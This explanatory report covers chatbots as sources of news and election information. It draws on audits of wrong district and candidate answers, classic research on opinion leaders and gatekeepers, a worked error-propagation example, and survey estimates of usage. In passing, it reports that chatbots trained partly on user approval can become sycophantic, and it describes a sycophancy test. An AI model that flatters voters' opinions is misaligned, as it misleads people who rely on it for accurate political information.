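# Chatbots as a Source of News and Election Information

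## What a chatbot does with a question about news or an election

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok or Meta AI, is a program that answers questions in conversation. It runs on a large language model, which learns from an enormous amount of text to predict which words come next. Some people now use chatbots to follow the news and elections, which they once did through newspapers, broadcasters, friends and family. All of these sources are intermediaries, meaning that they stand between events and the public and select, explain or pass on information. The two-step flow, an older theory of communication, holds that most people get media messages through better-informed acquaintances, who can also dispute the messages they pass on. A chatbot is in the same position as these acquaintances but selects and explains information in quite a different way.

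### One question, step by step

Suppose that in July 2026 a voter in Memphis, Tennessee, gives a chatbot a street address and asks which congressional district it is in and who is running there. For decades Memphis was the base of a single district. In May the state legislature split the surrounding county among three districts that extend into rural areas (Lieb and Hall, *A new Tennessee congressional map that splits Memphis is making its debut*, 2026). Steve Cohen, the Democrat who had long held the seat, then ended his campaign, and each party had a four-person primary in the redrawn 9th District.

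In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Washington Post journalists Schaul and Duncan (2026) asked six popular chatbots for a voter guide for an address in every US county. The chatbots named no congressional district in 48 percent of their answers, and when they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time.

A chatbot starts with what its model learned in training, which includes nothing after a cut-off date. If the cut-off falls before May 2026, the model has the old Memphis map, with Cohen as the sitting member and a likely candidate. Companies cannot retrain fast enough to keep up with such changes. Alex Sanderford of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told Fortune (2024) that its model was "not trained frequently enough to provide real-time information about specific elections". For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), de la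 Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) sent voters' questions to six models in June 2026. DeepSeek's answers gave 2024 election dates 15 times and treated 2025 as the current election cycle 36 times.

A web search can fix this. Instead of answering right away, the model can produce a search request, which the software around it runs before returning the results to the model. Links in the answer may be the user's only sign that a search took place. In the ISD test, only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and among those in Spanish, fewer than one in ten were. The researchers think the model probably ran no search in these cases. The result fits the expectation that searching helps, though questions that trigger no search may also differ from those that do.

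A chatbot that searches the web must also choose which pages to use. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), researchers built this step themselves to imitate a chatbot with internet access. Their model sent a query to Google, extracted the results, considered how they bore on the question, and repeated the process if necessary before writing its answer. An unreliable page can lead even a good model to a wrong answer. When ChatGPT gave the wrong district for an address in Burke County, Georgia, Schaul and Duncan traced the error to a voter-guide website that had put the county in the wrong district and that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him, has since fixed the error.

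Official pages are probably a better source, though they also have problems. Five of the six models in the ISD test gave an outdated deadline for Arizona voters who need to fix a mismatched signature on a mail ballot. When nearly every model makes the same mistake, the more likely cause is a lack of current pages that are easy to find, which is how de la Fuente and colleagues interpret it. Officials sometimes make mistakes too. After Tennessee split Nashville among three districts in 2022, the state found that more than 3,000 voters in the area had the wrong district assignment and that more than 430 had voted in the wrong race, according to Hanna and Brook (2026), in *GOP rush to redraw U.S. House seats creates voter confusion*.

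Matching an address to a district is difficult for a chatbot because it takes a map, and most of what a search returns is prose. A page that names the county is enough where the whole county lies in one district, but it is no longer enough in Memphis. States United's *AI and Elections*, a US study of ChatGPT and Google's AI answers, found that ChatGPT mentioned the state's election site in 88 percent of answers about the nearest polling place, but in only about a third of answers to other questions. The study offers a similar explanation: without the voter's address and a precinct map, the only responsible answer is a link to the official lookup tool.

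The model can also introduce errors when it writes the answer, because it composes new sentences instead of copying a record. For an address in Wyoming, Claude described a US Senate race between Curt Meier and Ana Cordova. Both are real candidates, but Meier is running for state treasurer and Cordova for superintendent of public instruction. An answer can also contain more than one mistake. Google's AI Mode, a chat interface inside Google Search, placed a Maryland address in the 5th District when it is in the 4th, then listed Steny Hoyer as the 5th's candidate, although Hoyer had announced his retirement in January.

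Omissions are harder to spot. Utah asks mail voters for four digits of an identification number, but still counts a ballot without them if the signature matches. When the ISD researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature fallback. They also asked broader questions about voting by mail, as most voters would. Of those 36 answers, nine mentioned the digits, and only four of the nine explained the fallback.

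The company also shapes the answer through the system prompt, a text that the app places before the voter's question and that the voter never sees. It can set the tone, the length and the treatment of political topics. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, complain that companies disclose changes to these prompts inconsistently, so the same question can start to get a different kind of answer without notice.

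Some systems also run separate filters, which check the question before it reaches the model or the answer before it reaches the voter. The chatbot may then refuse to answer, or show a link or standard message instead. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the European and US elections of 2024. The code of Copilot's web page suggested to them that Microsoft had added a blocking layer on top of the model in May 2024. Users who triggered it saw a message beginning "Looks like I can't respond to this topic". A refusal doesn't give voters false information, but a filter can also block harmless questions, and then the voter has to look elsewhere.

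The last addition is a banner that Claude's app shows on election questions, directing people to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with information for each jurisdiction. The model doesn't write the banner, so the banner stays correct even when the answer is wrong. Its weakness is that it appears below the answer. Schaul and Duncan found that warnings and links to official tools often came after hundreds of words of partly incorrect guidance. After they contacted the companies, Amazon paused Alexa's ability to make voter guides, a change that requires no retraining.

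### The app, the search summary and the developer interface

The Memphis voter might get an AI answer without opening a chatbot or asking for one, because a Google search can show an AI search summary, a machine-written answer above the ordinary results. The summary is a separate product from the Gemini app and AI Mode, so Google can change it independently. Around 2 February 2026, in the middle of the States United study, Google began replacing its summaries on election questions with plain lists of links. Spot checks on the same days still found written summaries on other topics.

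Many researchers use neither product. They send their questions through the developer interface, or API, which lets programmers use a model from their own software. The API is easy to automate, but it leaves out much of what the company adds to the model in its app, which raises the question of how much those additions matter.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts from nine standard tests to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent each prompt through both the app and the developer interface, five times each and within seconds of one another. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the developer interface than through the app. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4. The rankings of the seven systems through the two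 channels only partly matched (a correlation of 0.52).

The widest gap between the developer interface and the app came on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking. The test presents a personal dispute in two versions, with the moral roles reversed, and counts how often the model sides with the storyteller in both. Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28 points better through the developer interface. This difference matters when testing whether a chatbot flatters a voter's opinions.

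To find the cause, Wang and colleagues then pasted publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts into the developer interface. This made the answers vary from run to run about as much as the app's, but the accuracy gap did not change. Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect. Outsiders cannot inspect several other possible causes, including the exact version of the model behind the app. None of the tests concerned elections, and the researchers turned web search off where they could, so the size of the gap for the Memphis question is unknown.

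On sensitive topics, the difference between a chatbot's web and developer interfaces seems to come partly from filters. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, put 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini through both interfaces. An AI judge rated 18 percent of each chatbot's web answers as moderated, against 13 percent of ChatGPT's developer-interface answers and 9 percent of Gemini's. The judge agreed only weakly with human raters on moderation, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size. The difference was starker for the 2024 German state elections. AlgorithmWatch found that Gemini in the browser blocked election questions very effectively. Its developer interface answered them, and 45 to 60 percent of the answers were inaccurate, but almost no ordinary Gemini user would have seen those errors.

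Companies have used this point to dismiss criticism. When Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* tested models through developer interfaces in 2024, a Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless". That goes too far, because other companies build their own apps and websites on these interfaces, and voters may use them without knowing whose model is inside. Anthropic and Meta also told Proof News that the election safeguards in their chatbots did not carry over to the developer interface, which makes those third-party apps more worrying. Still, results from a developer interface may not hold for the company's own chatbot. ISD acknowledges that this limit applies to five of the six models in its test. It questioned the sixth, Meta's chatbot, by hand.

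### Four kinds of question

Some users ask chatbots what happened in the news. The facts may be hours old, and outlets may disagree about them, so a grader has to judge framing and choice of sources as well as accuracy. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a test by the company Forum AI in which 90 percent of answers about elections failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection" and nearly 36 percent contained a factual error. Most of the failures therefore came from the other two criteria, where graders have more room to disagree.

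Questions about how to vote have official answers in law and on state websites, so a researcher can write down the correct answer before testing a chatbot. These questions are harder to answer correctly when the rules have conditions or have recently changed. A chatbot can state the right rule but leave out the exception that applies to the person asking.

A question about who is standing and what they propose asks for both a list and an interpretation. The official list of candidates can change. When States United was collecting answers, Arizona had at least nine declared candidates for governor and filing was still open. ChatGPT named no false candidates in its lists for governors' races, but most of the lists left someone out. Answers about proposals are even harder to judge, because a summary of a candidate's programme can be unbalanced even if every sentence in it is correct.

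Researchers can't check advice on whom to vote for against a correct answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a self-described liberal Democrat who asked Claude for help with the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She wanted links to progressive groups and strategic options, above all for keeping the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than Nithya Raman. Pratt lost, and Bass and Raman advanced. Whether Claude's advice was good depends on what the polls showed that week and how much she preferred one woman to the other. Researchers instead check whether the advice leans toward one party, whether it stays the same when they repeat the question, and whether it matches a voting advice application, a website that compares a voter's policy answers with party positions by a fixed rule.

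### What each method can show

Surveys record what people say they do and how much they trust the answers they get. According to Anchor Change, one in five UK adults reported using an AI chatbot or AI search service for information about the 2026 Scottish election. Surveys can miss people who read a machine-written summary without realising what it was, and they do not measure whether the answers were right. To check accuracy, researchers run audits, in which they send a system a fixed set of questions and grade its answers against a reference. An audit usually captures one moment and a user with no history, but real users increasingly get personalised answers, shaped by what the system has stored or inferred about them, including from earlier chats. Monitoring repeats the same questions for months. Metaxa and Engler's weekly project detected a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion in September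 2025 that was gone a week later. Researchers running a single audit would have either missed the rise or mistaken it for normal behaviour. Monitoring can show when such a change happened but seldom why. To learn whether an answer changes what people know, think or do, researchers need an experiment that randomly assigns some people to talk to the chatbot and others to get something else. This can show cause and effect for the people and topics in the study, but not how often such conversations happen outside it.

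## How friends, family and news organisations filter political information

Chatbots are still a minor source of political information. *Where Americans get and trust political information*, a survey by Washington University in St. Louis, found that more than seven in ten Americans had used traditional or social media for it in the past week, while about two in ten had used AI chatbots. The older sources filter information heavily before it reaches anyone, and much of the theory about how they do so comes from studies of newspapers and neighbours between 1940 and 1960. Those studies provide a standard for judging chatbots, though they suggest that friends and family are worse filters than people tend to assume.

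### Opinion leaders and the two-step flow

In 1940 the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet interviewed a panel of 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, every month from May to November to see how the presidential campaign between Franklin Roosevelt and Wendell Willkie changed their votes. Their book *The People's Choice* (1944) reported that it changed few of them. Fifty-three percent of the panel kept their initial preference. Another 14 percent moved from indecision to the party that their income, religion and place of residence predicted, and only 8 percent switched from one party to the other.

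On an average day, at least 10 percent more panel members discussed the campaign than listened to a major speech or read about it in a newspaper. The researchers also asked whether respondents had recently tried to convince anyone of their political ideas, and whether anyone had recently asked them for political advice. Based on the answers, they classed about a fifth as "opinion leaders", who followed the campaign in the media more closely than the rest. These findings led to the idea of a two-step flow, in which these better-informed acquaintances pass on what they learn from the media.

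Lazarsfeld and his colleagues made a good guess when they proposed that political ideas pass from the media to opinion leaders, and from them to other people. But they had sampled individuals, so they almost never interviewed both people in a conversation. They knew who claimed to give advice, but not who took it or whether it made any difference.

For *Personal Influence* (1955), Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld asked several hundred women in Decatur, Illinois, to name the people who had influenced their recent decisions about shopping, fashion, films and public affairs, then looked for the people named. Influence mostly passed between people of similar standing who saw each other often, and in public affairs it frequently came from a husband or father. A woman whom others consulted about films was not especially likely to be consulted about politics, but Alan Marcus and Raymond Bauer reanalysed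 the figures in 1964 and found more overlap between the fields than chance would produce.

Katz reviewed this and other follow-up studies in *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957) and judged that they had largely confirmed the hypothesis while refining it. Opinion leaders used the media more than other people did, but they too relied mainly on other people when making up their own minds, so the flow could have more than two steps. Katz also separated the reasons why anyone becomes an opinion leader into who they are, what they know and whom they know. A chatbot can match a well-informed neighbour's knowledge, but it has no social ties and no standing in the neighbour's church or union.

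### Gatekeepers and limited effects

Before opinion leaders can pass on a news story, an editor has to publish it. David Manning White, a journalism professor, took the term "gatekeeper" from the psychologist Kurt Lewin and applied it to one such editor in an article published in 1950. For a week in February 1949, at White's request, the wire editor of a Midwestern morning newspaper, whom White called "Mr. Gates", kept every wire story he rejected and wrote his reason on it. The news agencies sent about 12,400 column inches that week, and Mr. Gates printed about a tenth. Many of his reasons were practical, such as lack of space or having a better version of the same story. Others were personal, such as "propaganda" and "He's too Red".

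White concluded that news selection was highly subjective. But the sociologist Paul Hirsch re-examined White's figures in 1977 and found that the editor, Mr. Gates, had printed roughly the same mix of topics as the three news agencies had sent him, so the agencies had largely set the proportions even though he chose the stories. Similarly, a chatbot that searches the web can only give an answer as varied as the pages the search returns.

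Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) brought together the research on persuasion and is the book people usually associate with the terms "limited effects" and "minimal effects". Klapper argued that mass media alone seldom change people's minds and usually strengthen the opinions they already hold. People choose messages they agree with and remember them better, and the groups they belong to press them to conform when their views diverge. Klapper allowed for exceptions, the most important being new issues, on which people have no opinion and no group has yet taken a side.

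The best-known attack on this view is Todd Gitlin's *Media Sociology* (1978). Gitlin objected that Lazarsfeld's school had looked only for specific, measurable, short-term changes in individuals and, having found few, declared the media unimportant. This method would miss the effect of a newspaper that kept a subject out of public discussion for twenty years. Gitlin also cited the school's own Decatur data, in which 58 percent of the women's changes of opinion on public affairs had taken place without any personal contact that they could remember. Public affairs was the only one of the study's four fields that concerned politics, and the result there was poor support for a theory about personal contact.

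Two other lines of research fit Gitlin's complaint. Paul Deutschmann and Wayne Danielson found in 1960 that most people learned of major news events directly from the media and talked about them afterwards, which suggests that friends matter more for interpreting news than for delivering it. In 1972 Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw compared what 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, had considered the main issues of the 1968 campaign with the issues the media had emphasised. The two rankings matched almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.97. The correlation can't show whether the media influenced voters or the reverse, but later experiments that varied the content of news broadcasts found that coverage does change which problems people think are important. The media may therefore have a lot of influence over which subjects people have opinions about, even if they have little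 over the opinions themselves.

### From two steps to one

The limited-effects view also rests on studies from a time when Americans belonged to parties, churches, unions and service clubs in large numbers, and these groups filtered much of the political information their members received (Bennett and Iyengar, 2008). If membership declines, there are fewer places for this filtering to happen.

In *The One-Step Flow of Communication*, Bennett and Manheim (2006) argued that campaigns and advertisers could by then use data about individuals to send each of them a message fitted to their circumstances, a job that opinion leaders used to do. They also argued that the remaining opinion leaders were more likely to reinforce what people already half believed than to change how they saw an issue.

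How far this has happened is hard to measure. *Beyond Direct Retweets* (2026) looked for both kinds of flow in Italian Twitter traffic about COVID-19 by counting small recurring patterns of retweets. In one pattern, users took material directly from a news source, and in others it reached them through a political leader's account. The mediated patterns were less frequent within political communities. The researchers took this as a sign that two-step flow had limited influence there, though it appeared to play a larger role when they described the network in a second way. Retweets don't capture what people tell their friends and family, so the result applies only to the platform. Bennett and Manheim's 2006 article was about senders who target their messages, though the paper describes their theory as one about platforms' recommendation systems.

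A chatbot fits neither model well. Like an opinion leader, it takes in the news and passes on a summary, but no group is present to object. As in the one-step flow, the message is made for one person, but that person has asked for it.

### Whether conversation protects people

People who ask a chatbot instead of each other may not be losing a protection against propaganda. Lazarsfeld and the sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1948 that propaganda works best when face-to-face contact reinforces it, so conversation could help propagandists as easily as hinder them. *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge* (Pooley, 2023), a history of Lazarsfeld's research bureau, shows that he applied the same findings about media and personal influence to sharply different purposes between the late 1930s and the early 1950s.

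The experiment that most favours the protective view is James Druckman and Kjersten Nelson's *Framing and Deliberation* (2003). Participants read an article that presented a proposal to reform campaign finance as a matter of either free speech or special interests buying influence. Among people who went straight to the questionnaire, the version they had read changed their opinion, which is known as a framing effect. Others first discussed the issue in small groups. The effect survived discussion when everyone in the group had read the same version, but disappeared when the group included readers of both. Ten days later it had faded even among people who had not discussed the issue.

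Druckman got a less comforting result with Matthew Levendusky and Audrey McLain in *No Need to Watch* (2018). Some participants watched partisan television and then talked with others who had not. Through these conversations, the programme influenced people who had never seen it, especially among supporters of the same party. This fits Lazarsfeld's two-step flow, with the opinion leader amplifying the message. Studies that look only at a partisan channel's own audience therefore underestimate its effect.

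The results of the two experiments can be reconciled because the groups differed. In the mixed groups of 2003, someone had read something different, while in the like-minded groups of 2018, the people who had not watched knew little that could contradict what they heard. Talking to others helps when at least one of them knows something else or has a reason to doubt. If a Memphis voter has the wrong congressional district and mentions it to three friends who have not looked it up, all three will accept the mistake.

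Neither experiment shows what in the conversation made the difference. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) explains that assigning people at random to a conversation reveals the effect of being assigned to it, but not the effect of what anyone said. Participants shape the conversation themselves, so a talkative partisan has a different one from a shy partisan, and the same traits affect their opinions. The paper is mainly about experiments with chatbots, but it treats the problem as the same in kind when both parties are human. Druckman and Nelson can therefore attribute the difference to the mix of people in the groups, which they controlled, but not to any particular argument.

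People also choose whom they talk to, which they cannot do in laboratory groups. In *Facilitating Communication Across Lines of Political Difference*, Mutz and Martin (2001) asked whether Americans encountered more disagreement through friends or through the news. Their main data came from a telephone survey of 780 people just before the 1996 presidential election. Respondents named up to three people they talked to about politics and answered five questions about how much they agreed with each one. They then answered the same questions about colleagues, fellow members of voluntary associations, newspapers, television news, news magazines and talk shows.

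People encountered more disagreement in every kind of news source than among the people they talked to, and they encountered the most in newspapers and television. The closer the relationship, the less disagreement people encountered. On a standardised index where higher numbers mean more disagreement, casual acquaintances scored 0.12, friends −0.24, close friends −1.11, and spouses and relatives −1.76. People also talked most often with those who agreed with them most.

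People tend to assume that friends agree with them and that newspapers don't, and either mistake would by itself make newspapers seem to bring more disagreement than friends. Mutz and Martin checked for this with a 1992 election study that had also interviewed the friends and analysed the newspapers. Respondents did misjudge newspapers, with 31 percent seeing more disagreement than the content justified and 21 percent seeing less. But they had read most of their friends correctly, and newspapers still brought significantly more disagreement when the researchers used the friends' own answers and the actual newspaper content.

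Mutz and Martin explain the gap by people's ability and desire to avoid opposing views. In 1996 most American towns had one daily paper, and the national television networks sounded much alike, so people had little choice. They also had less reason to avoid an article they disagreed with than a relative they disagreed with, because disagreeing with a relative can cause offence. It has since become much easier to avoid opposing views in the news. Mutz and Martin made an exception for talk shows and political websites, where people can pick a source that shares their politics, and there are many more of those now.

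People should have less desire to avoid opposing views when they use a chatbot, because asking it for the best case against their own candidate has no social consequences. But they also have more control over what they hear than newspaper readers do, because they can word their questions to get the answers they want. Which effect is larger is an empirical question that the 1996 data can't settle.

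Friends also lose information when they pass on news. Taylor Carlson tested this in *Through the Grapevine* (2019) by having people read a news article and write a message about it for someone else. Other people then read either the article or one of the messages, and those who read a message learned significantly less. The exception was a message from someone both knowledgeable and like-minded, which taught people as many facts as the article did. Such a person resembles Lazarsfeld's opinion leader, but most people have some friends who do not fit that description.

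### The jobs of a buffer

A buffer is an intermediary that weakens, checks or disputes a message before a person acts on it. Newspapers, broadcasters and acquaintances share the work of selecting what matters, checking whether it is true, disputing it, answering for mistakes, and giving many people the same facts, but none of them does all of it. Friends, for example, are bad at giving many people the same facts, and a newspaper can't interrupt a reader who has misunderstood it.

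A chatbot can easily reduce a dozen pages to a paragraph, but it selects information in response to a question, and Mr. Gates did not wait for one. A Memphis resident who read a local paper in May 2026 would probably have learned, without asking, that the legislature had split the district. Utah's rule on mail ballots was a smaller example of the same weakness, because voters had to know about the rule to hear about it from a chatbot.

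A chatbot with web search can also check a claim against an official page in seconds, which few friends would bother to do. It has trouble with facts that are not on any page it can find, or that only an incorrect page states clearly. In the Burke County case, a reporter could have phoned the county election office. The system that checks an answer is also usually the one that wrote it, whereas newspapers have long had someone other than the writer read the copy.

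It is harder to judge how well chatbots dispute political claims. They can argue any side on request, and people already use them in public arguments. *'Grok, is this true?'* (2026) examined 525 replies in which users of the social network X called on its chatbot, Grok, under posts by Portuguese parties and leaders before the May 2025 election. Most of the requests were negative in tone, and only 1 percent were positive. In these cases, the chatbot joined the dispute because a user called on it, whereas a good friend objects without being asked and keeps objecting. A chatbot can correct a false claim in a question, but companies train these systems partly on users' approval, which can make them sycophantic.

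A chatbot cannot answer for its mistakes. It often apologises to a user who complains, but it cannot find other users who got the same wrong date, and it faces no consequences for being wrong. A newspaper prints corrections for the same readers and risks a libel suit, and a friend who sends someone to the wrong polling place will probably be blamed for it. The company behind a chatbot can take some responsibility for its errors, as Amazon did with Alexa's voter guides, but courts have so far given companies little reason to do more. In 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement. The judge relied partly on the warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and on the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it.

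Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, but their design works against giving many people the same facts, because each answer is written for one person's question and sometimes uses information the system has about that person. When a newspaper misdescribes a candidate, both the candidate and the opponent read it. Curt Meier would have had no ordinary way of finding out that Claude had put him in the wrong race.

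### From sorting speech to writing it

This last difference is central to a recent theory of chatbots as political intermediaries. In *Inaccuracies, omissions, and bullshit*, Jang, McGregor and Neill (2026) argue that the companies behind chatbots hold a new kind of power. Social media companies decide which of their users' posts to rank highly, recommend or remove, which the paper calls "curative governance". Chatbot companies produce the speech themselves, which it calls "generative governance". Rules written for curative governance, about removing posts or explaining a ranking, cannot be applied to generative governance because there is no post and no author to whom a user could object.

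On a social network, a voter who doubts a claim can see who made it, read the replies and judge the person. A chatbot's answer presents claims from a state election office and an amateur's website in the same even tone. Chatbots can also fail by hedging, which a system that only sorts content can't do. Jang and colleagues list hedging alongside plain inaccuracies, omissions and "bullshit", which philosophers use as a technical term for speech produced without regard to whether it is true.

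Chatbots that search the web sort human speech as well as generating text, and many of the errors in their answers arise in the sorting. Other intermediaries also generate text. Reporters have always put other people's statements into their own sentences, and so does a neighbour who explains a ballot measure. Chatbots are new in combining a writer's discretion with a platform's reach, without the fixed text that lets outsiders check a writer. Jang and colleagues support the argument with an audit of ChatGPT-4o mini in the last two weeks before the 2024 election, which shows that one small model, since superseded, gave poor answers. The claim about power does not depend on those errors, and it arguably matters more if the answers are right, since people then have less reason to look elsewhere.

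Other researchers have adopted the intermediary view without the claim about power. *Exploring the Impact of Generative AI on Public Engagement and Information Dynamics* (Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues, 2026) introduces a journal issue on generative AI as an "information intermediary". That puts chatbots in a line of intermediaries that begins with the opinion leader. *Where Are Opinion Leaders Leading Us?* (Katz, 2015) observed that the idea of the opinion leader had been on the agenda of media studies for 70 years.

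*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) examines AI used between people who are exchanging opinions, as when a language model polishes a LinkedIn post or adds context to someone else's. In that case people still filter information for each other, but some of what they pass on is AI-generated, so someone who never opens a chatbot can still get its answer from a friend who did.

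### How many errors get past three friends: an illustration

Some invented numbers help to show why this matters. Suppose that a source gives a wrong answer 12 percent of the time. The person who receives it mentions it to three friends, one after another. Each friend has a 30 percent chance of catching an error and putting it right, and whether one friend catches it has no bearing on whether the next one does. Each friend therefore lets 70 percent of the errors through:

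0.12 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.041

If three friends in turn each miss 70 percent of the errors that reach them, about a third of the original errors remain (0.7³ = 0.34), and about 4 percent of all answers are still wrong.

Friends can also introduce errors, as the people in Carlson's experiment did. If each friend turns a correct answer into a wrong one with probability *a*, a share *w* of wrong answers becomes 0.7*w* + *a*(1 − *w*) after a friend speaks. When *a* is 2 percent, the three friends reduce the error rate only to 8.1 percent. When *a* is 5 percent, the error rate rises to 13.7 percent, and the person would have done better to talk to nobody. The friends have no net effect when each turns about one correct answer in 24 into a wrong one.

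In the third case, the friends are still honest, but they all look the answer up in the same chatbot. If that chatbot is not the original source and catches 30 percent of the errors, three friends together also catch only 30 percent, because they all get the same reply. If it is the chatbot that made the error, and it repeats the error, the friends do not catch it.

| Who checks the answer | Answers still wrong |
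|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.0% |
| One friend | 8.4% |
| Three friends, each judging independently | 4.1% |
| Three friends who each spoil 2% of correct answers | 8.1% |
| Three friends who each spoil 5% of correct answers | 13.7% |
| Three friends who all ask one other chatbot | 8.4% |
| Three friends who all ask the chatbot that made the error | 12.0% |

The last two rows are worst cases, because a chatbot asked the same question three times does not always give the same answer, and the repeats may catch a few errors. The 4.1 percent figure is too low for real friends, who are not independent. They read the same paper, and Mutz and Martin's figures suggest that the closest ones are the least likely to disagree. A single chatbot could also be a better checker than a friend. If it caught 66 percent of errors, it would do as well alone as the three independent friends, and that may not be difficult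 for a question with a clear official answer.

Even then, the errors would be distributed differently. If 10,000 people ask the same question about an election and check the answer independently, with a 4.1 percent error rate, about 410 of them end up with a wrong answer, whatever the question. If they all rely on one chatbot that is wrong on 4.1 percent of questions and always repeats itself, the average is the same, but all 10,000 are wrong on about four questions in a hundred and nobody is wrong on the rest. 10,000 voters with the same wrong deadline can change the result of a local race, which a few hundred scattered mistakes rarely would. Switching to another chatbot may not help them if most chatbots share the mistake, as with the Arizona deadline. The one advantage of a shared error is that it has fewer causes, so correcting a single web page may be enough to fix it.

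## How many people ask chatbots about politics, and which sources they use less

In October 2026, about three weeks before the US midterm elections, 8 percent of American adults, equivalent to roughly 21 million people, said they were using chatbots to find information about the elections. Van Green (2026) reported the figure in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, based on a survey of 5,273 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation.

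*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a local news site's article on the same survey, lists what the 427 respondents in this group used chatbots for. Seventy-six percent looked for candidates' positions, 71 percent checked things they had heard or read elsewhere, and 65 percent looked up candidates' lives and careers. Forty percent wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. With so few respondents, each of these percentages could be off by nearly six points. The figures imply that only about 3 percent of all adults asked a chatbot for help in choosing a candidate.

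Pew finished its interviews on 18 October, so it missed anyone who first asked a chatbot just before the election. That probably matters most for questions about polling places, which many people ask shortly before they vote.

### Why the estimates run from 8 to 44 percent

Other pollsters have published much higher numbers. Most of the spread comes from whom they asked and what they counted as a yes.

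The simplest reason estimates differ is that some are percentages of all adults and others are percentages of chatbot users. About half of American adults use chatbots, and 15 percent of those users were asking about the election in October, so the same Pew survey supports both 8 percent of adults and 15 percent of users. Reporters sometimes mix up the two bases. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults for Pew in February and found that about four in ten of all respondents used chatbots to search for information. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reported this as about 42 percent of chatbot users, which would halve the number of people.

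The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, surveyed 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election. Its paper *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports that 32 percent of chatbot users, or 13 percent of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot to look for information directly relevant to their vote. British users in 2024 were twice as likely to do this as American users in 2026, which is odd because chatbots were better and more familiar by 2026. AISI's question was probably broader. Someone who had asked a chatbot about immigration policy could reasonably say yes to AISI and no to Pew, which asked about the elections themselves.

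Pollsters also differ in whether they ask what people have done, are doing or expect to do. In May 2026 the Rainey Center, a US policy group, asked voters whether they had ever used AI tools to learn about politics or make a decision as a voter, and 9 percent said they had, according to Anchor Change. In the same month the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters which sources they were likely to use to learn about candidates, and 15 percent said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot, according to Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026). It makes sense that the figure for intentions is higher, since it is easy to say that one might do something. Change Research also recruited its respondents through online ads and text messages and surveyed them all online, which may have brought in more people who are comfortable with chatbots.

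The share of people open to using a chatbot for political decisions can be several times the share who have done so. *Will LLMs Help or Hinder the Democratic Process?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, cites a British survey in which 4.5 percent had used a chatbot to help decide how to vote, while 14.1 percent were open to doing so. CSIS also describes the Rainey Center's 9 percent as people who "planned to use" chatbots to research the midterms, although the pollster had asked about past use. That figure therefore doesn't contradict the 15 percent from Change Research, which measured voters' plans.

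Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, based on a survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025, found that 2 percent got news from chatbots often, 7 percent sometimes and 16 percent rarely. The total is 9 percent, or 25 percent if "rarely" counts. In February 2026, 13 percent told Gottfried and colleagues that they used chatbots for news. People chose that answer from a list of uses, without saying how often, so the two surveys do not show a rise from 9 to 13 percent.

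Surveys of weekly use agree more closely. The AP-NORC Center, run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, polled 1,036 adults in late July and early August for *State of the Facts 2026*. It found that 11 percent got information about the government from a chatbot at least once a day, and another 11 percent at least once a week. The total of 22 percent is close to Washington University's finding that two in ten had used chatbots for political information in the past week. The international figure is lower, at 10 percent weekly use of chatbots for news, up from 7 percent a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, a survey of internet users in dozens of countries.

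The highest estimate, 44 percent, depends on how the question was asked. In March 2026 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 adults to tick their reasons for "using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" (*Views on AI in elections*, 2026). People who never did so had to find that option in the list. It was chosen by 56 percent, and the other 44 percent ticked at least one reason. But Pew found a month earlier that only about half of adults use chatbots at all, so Verasight's figure would mean that nearly nine in ten chatbot users ask about politics, which is hard to believe. A question that assumes people do something invites them to think of any occasion when they might have done it, even a single fact-check last year.

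| Survey | Date | Who answered | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Green | Oct 2026 | US adults | Using a chatbot for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Rainey Center, in Anchor Change | May 2026 | US voters | Ever used AI to learn about politics or decide as a voter | 9% |
| Pew Research Center | Aug 2025 | US adults | Gets news from chatbots often or sometimes | 9% |
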